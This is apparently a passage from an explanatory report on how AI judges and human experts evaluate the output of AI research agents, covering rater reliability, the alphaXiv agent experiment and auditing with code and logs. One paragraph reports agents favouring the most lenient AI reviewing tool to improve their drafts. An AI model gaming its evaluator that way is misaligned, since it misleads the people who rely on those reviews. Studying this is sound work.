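| AI reviewer: fail | 7 | 4 |

The AI reviewer therefore failed about four of the nine analyses that most of the human reviewers failed, and seven that most of them passed. Kappa would be about 0.20, higher than the roughly 0.06 between two human reviewers, but the majority of three people is a more stable standard than one person. These counts are approximate. They imply that the AI reviewer passed 73% of this sample, compared with 86% of all 160 analyses.

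Scores also depend on which model does the judging. In *EO-Agents*, Ghazanfari, Tabrizian and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge 160 AI hypotheses about combining NASA datasets. The judge explained about 25% of the variation in importance scores, while the model that wrote the hypothesis explained less than 2%. Developers who use different judges therefore can't compare their agents' scores.

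Ghazanfari and colleagues conclude that rankings are more stable, because 159 of the 160 hypotheses moved by no more than two points across four judging conditions. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because on a five-point scale, which the system's filter used and the judges may have used too, a two-point shift could move a hypothesis from the middle to the top. No human experts rated the hypotheses, so the study can't show which model was the better judge.

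An agent can also learn which judge is the most lenient. In the shadow evaluations, the agents used several AI reviewing tools to improve their drafts. According to R&D World, they gave too much weight to the most lenient tool and cited it in their final reports, but the human experts rejected both papers.

### Whether expert disagreement limits a judge

Liu and colleagues argue in *Navigating Ideation Space* that nobody should expect an automatic method to agree with an expert more than experts agree with one another. They therefore describe their program's correlation of 0.37 with experts' novelty scores as close to the practical upper limit.

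The argument sounds reasonable but is mathematically wrong. Suppose that each expert's score is the sum of a judgement that all the experts share and an error of the expert's own. Let r be the reliability of one score, which is the share of its variance that comes from the shared judgement. Two experts' scores then correlate at r, because both contain errors. A perfect judge would report the shared judgement with no error, so a comparison with one expert would include only that expert's error. The correlation would be

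√r,

which is always higher than r unless r is 0 or 1. If r is 0.26, as it was for these novelty scores, a perfect judge would correlate with a single expert at 0.51, about twice as strongly as another expert would.

In *Navigating Ideation Space*, GPT-5.2 exceeded the supposed limit that experts' agreement with each other places on a model's agreement with them. The experts' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was at most 0.26, while GPT-5.2's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.43, or 0.46 when comparing only rank order. The real limit is higher than the supposed one because Liu and colleagues compared the models with the average of several experts' scores, which contains less error than a single score.

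Similar reasoning applies to pairs of papers. If two sets of reviewers put a pair in the same order 61% of the time and their scores follow a bell curve, the scores correlate at about 0.34. A perfect judge would correlate with one set of reviewers at √0.34, or 0.58, and would match their order about 70% of the time. Bao and colleagues are therefore right to treat 61% as a minimum for a reliable judge. Their model's 69% on novelty in biology would be close to the 70% maximum if scientists' ratings of hypotheses were as reliable as conference reviews, but we don't know whether they are.

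The square root is a limit only for a judge that measures what the experts have in common. A judge that also learned one expert's preferences could match that expert more closely. Bao and colleagues tried something like this by showing the language models the scientist's own ideas. This helped in most settings, but the gain was not significant for the model that searched the literature, and that model's novelty ratings sometimes became less accurate.

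"Perfect" also means only that the judge agrees with the experts' shared judgement. If most experts fail to recognise an old method under a new name, a judge that detects it will give ratings that correlate less with theirs. A low correlation can therefore mean that the judge is bad or, less often, that it is right where most experts are wrong.

### How many raters an idea needs

Yu and colleagues estimated how reliable the average novelty scores were for the 98 research ideas that Liu and colleagues also used. The ideas had 228 ratings, about 2.3 each. Yu and colleagues randomly split each idea's ratings into two halves, averaged each half and correlated the two sets of averages. Over 2,000 random splits, the mean correlation was 0.262.

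Half a panel is less reliable than a whole one. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts the reliability of a panel m times as large as one with reliability R:

new reliability = mR / (1 + (m − 1)R).

Doubling the half-panels gives 2 × 0.262 / 1.262, or about 0.42. The same formula shows how many raters would be needed to reach 0.8, a common standard for reliable scores:

m = 0.8(1 − 0.415) / (0.415 × 0.2) ≈ 5.6.

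Since the full panels had 2.3 raters on average, each idea would need about 13 raters. Starting instead from the alpha of 0.26 for a single rating gives 12.

| Raters per idea | Reliability of the average (derived) | Perfect judge's correlation with the average (derived) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 12 | 0.81 | 0.90 |

The estimate of roughly a dozen raters is reasonable but very uncertain. Yu and colleagues give a 95% interval of 0.113 to 0.605 for the full panels' reliability, so reaching 0.8 could take anywhere from about 6 to about 73 raters. The formula also assumes that raters are equally reliable, that their errors are independent and that new raters would resemble the existing ones. The half-panels were not all the same size, and Yu and colleagues applied the formula to rank correlations rather than the ordinary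 correlations it was developed for.

These figures allow a rough comparison between GPT-5.2 and a single expert. If the panels' reliability is 0.42, the highest correlation any judge could have with their averages is √0.42, or about 0.65. Dividing GPT-5.2's 0.46 by 0.65 gives an estimated correlation of 0.71 with the experts' shared judgement. A single expert's correlation with that shared judgement is about 0.5, so GPT-5.2 may predict it better than one expert does. But if the reliability is at the top of the interval, the estimates are about 0.59 for GPT-5.2 and 0.63 for the expert, so it is unclear from these data which is better.

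Yu and colleagues' AI judges correlated with the experts' average novelty scores at 0.36 to 0.41. A second expert panel of the same size should correlate with the first at about 0.42, so the AI judges seem to do almost as well. This result is also imprecise, and Yu and colleagues used the same 98 ideas to develop one of their judging methods, which could have made that method look better than it is.

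Averaging several AI judges didn't help much. A panel of three models from different companies correlated with the experts' novelty scores at 0.36 and 0.38 in the two sets of tests, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone reached 0.38 in both. Averaging removes errors only if they are independent, and the three models may make many of the same mistakes. The other two models were also weaker judges, which would lower the panel's correlation.

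Researchers who want to identify an agent's best ideas need many raters per idea. The opposite is true if they only want to know how good its ideas are on average. With n ideas and k different raters for each, the variance of the overall average is proportional to

(kr + 1 − r) / (nk).

For a fixed total of nk ratings, the variance is lowest when k is 1. With r at 0.26, using 12 raters per idea would make it almost four times as large, because the experts would cover only a twelfth as many ideas. By this measure, Mitchener and colleagues' use of one expert per Kosmos statement was efficient, but readers can't tell how much the verdicts depend on which expert gave them. Kim and colleagues made a sensible compromise by using one scientist for most papers and adding a second for 27 of the 82.

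### What reading missed in 936 agent studies

A large experiment in 2026 showed how much a judge can miss by reading only the text of a paper. The platform alphaXiv, where researchers discuss preprints, hosted AI agents from 35 laboratories for 12 weeks. People set the broad topics and budgets, and the agents chose hypotheses, ran computational experiments, criticised one another's work and produced 936 studies with code and data. The organisers released their report on 19 November, according to Báo Mới's *Gần 1.000 tác nhân AI cùng tham gia nghiên cứu khoa học* (2026).

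Two AI judges compared 202 of the agents' papers with similar preprints by people, without knowing which were which. *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026) gives the average scores out of 10.

| Criterion | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental rigour | 9.02 | 7.00 |
| Match between claims and evidence | 9.32 | 7.23 |
| Novelty | 7.05 | 7.45 |
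| Significance | 7.04 | 7.34 |

The agents were about two points ahead on rigour and 0.4 points behind on novelty. The real novelty gap may be much larger. Times Higher Education reports that 89% of the human papers introduced a genuinely new method, concept or problem setting, compared with 20% of the agents' papers. If those figures are right, the judges scored a very large difference as less than half a point, much as the models tested by Bao and colleagues gave nearly everything a similar score.

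The rigour scores are harder to believe. Both judges were language models, which may favour writing like their own. Yu and colleagues kept GPT-5.4 off their panel for this reason when they evaluated ideas it had written. More importantly, the judges rated the text, and an agent can describe its controls and settings in detail even if its code contains a mistake.

One laboratory created the Journal of Agent Research, whose AI reviewers examined the code and reran experiments on the original data. According to Times Higher Education, this caught flaws that AI reviewers had missed when they read only the text. Báo Mới reports that checking important criticisms against the code and data reversed the main conclusion in 77 of 156 cases.

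The 156 cases came from papers that had already attracted serious criticism, so this doesn't mean that half of the 936 studies were wrong. It is also unclear from the news report whether the paper's conclusion or the reviewer's was reversed. Either way, reading alone had failed to settle about half of these disputes correctly.

The experiment also shows why experts should answer separate questions. The four scores in the table show that the agents wrote careful-looking papers with fewer new ideas than people had. Averaging those scores gives the agents 8.1 and people 7.3, which would suggest to a reader that the agents had done better research. Similarly, the clinicians who rated CoDaS's findings scored them much higher for validity than for adding to existing measures. Separate questions show what experts disagree about, though they don't necessarily make experts agree more.

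### Giving experts the code and logs

Running the code can expose errors, but it can't establish that a paper is right. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out that code can run without error and still not calculate what the paper claims. Reproducing a published number, such as an accuracy of 0.91, isn't conclusive either. The number depends on how the researchers split and prepared the data and defined accuracy, and a wrong method can produce a similar figure by luck.

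Code also shows only the experiments the agent kept. Nihar Shah's team wants logs that record what an agent tried, what failed and what it reported, according to NDTV. In the team's test, an AI auditor was much better at finding faults when it had the logs and code as well as the paper. A log still leaves out analyses the agent never considered. The m-value helps with this by comparing a result with those from many other agents.

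Few people have the time to read all of an agent's logs. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) tested whether AI assistants can help. Eight machine-learning researchers looked for errors planted in a paper written by an agent. Four received the paper and the code and were told not to use AI tools. The other four also received saved records of the agent's work and AI auditors that could answer questions about it.

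Planting errors is a good idea because researchers can count how many of them each person finds, whereas in most of the studies above they could only compare experts with each other. The trial is very small, though. With four people in each group, a standard rank test is significant at the 5% level only if everyone in one group does better than everyone in the other. The groups also differ in two ways, so even a clear result wouldn't show whether the records or the AI auditors had helped.

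### Comparing two items instead of scoring one

Paired comparisons could make ratings more consistent by removing differences in strictness, but the evidence is mixed. The two experts who compared research proposals for Kargupta and colleagues agreed on most pairs, but many of those pairs were probably easy to judge. The experts who ranked AI literature reports for Hwang and colleagues agreed on just over half of pairs, partly because they valued different things. Some cared more about citations than others, for example, and paired comparisons don't remove that kind of difference.

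Strictness explained very little of the disagreement in the Norwegian grant reviews, so it may not be the main problem, though it seems to have mattered more in the ratings of papers by CoDaS and its competitors. A better test would have the same experts both score and compare the same items, which none of these studies did.

Comparisons also have practical drawbacks. There are 4,753 possible pairs of 98 ideas, so researchers would have to choose a sample and turn the results into a ranking with a formula like the one for Bao and colleagues' trained model. The ranking wouldn't show whether even the best idea was worth pursuing. To get an acceptance rate, researchers have to ask experts about at least some of the items separately.

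### Voting before and after a discussion

When experts discuss a finding, one of them can point out a decisive fact that the others missed. Twelve clinicians rated CoDaS's finding about sleep and depression, and only one marked it down because the depression questionnaire itself asks about sleep. If the clinicians had talked before a final vote, some of the others might well have lowered their scores.

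But discussion can produce agreement without improving the verdict. In the grant reviews that Carnes and Pier describe, discussion raised agreement within panels but not between them. A confident speaker or an early comment could have swayed each panel in a different direction.

Researchers can get the benefit of discussion and still measure independent agreement by asking experts to vote twice. The experts first submit scores and reasons privately, then discuss them and vote again. Researchers measure agreement from the first votes, then compare them with the second to see which objections changed people's minds. If two panels do this separately, researchers can also see whether discussion brings the panels closer together. None of the studies of AI research described here used this design, so its value for judging agents' findings is still uncertain.

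### Keeping the "unsure" answers

When experts must choose between yes and no, two with the same mild doubt may give opposite answers. An "unsure" option avoids this, but only if researchers keep the "unsure" answers. In the Kosmos evaluation, researchers converted some of these into definite verdicts after clarifying the statements. Keeping the original answers would have given readers more information. For example, if three of the eight rejected interpretations had originally been marked "unsure", the result would be 11 supported, five refuted and three unsure. The acceptance rate would then be between 58% and 74%, depending on how the three turned out.

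Busy experts can use an "unsure" option to avoid difficult items. The option also doesn't show why an expert is unsure. They may not know the method, or the report may not contain enough evidence for anyone to judge the statement. The expert who rejected Kosmos's claim about membrane lipids seems to have had the second problem. If a form listed the two reasons separately, researchers could send the statement to another expert in the first case and count it as a fault in the agent's report in the second.
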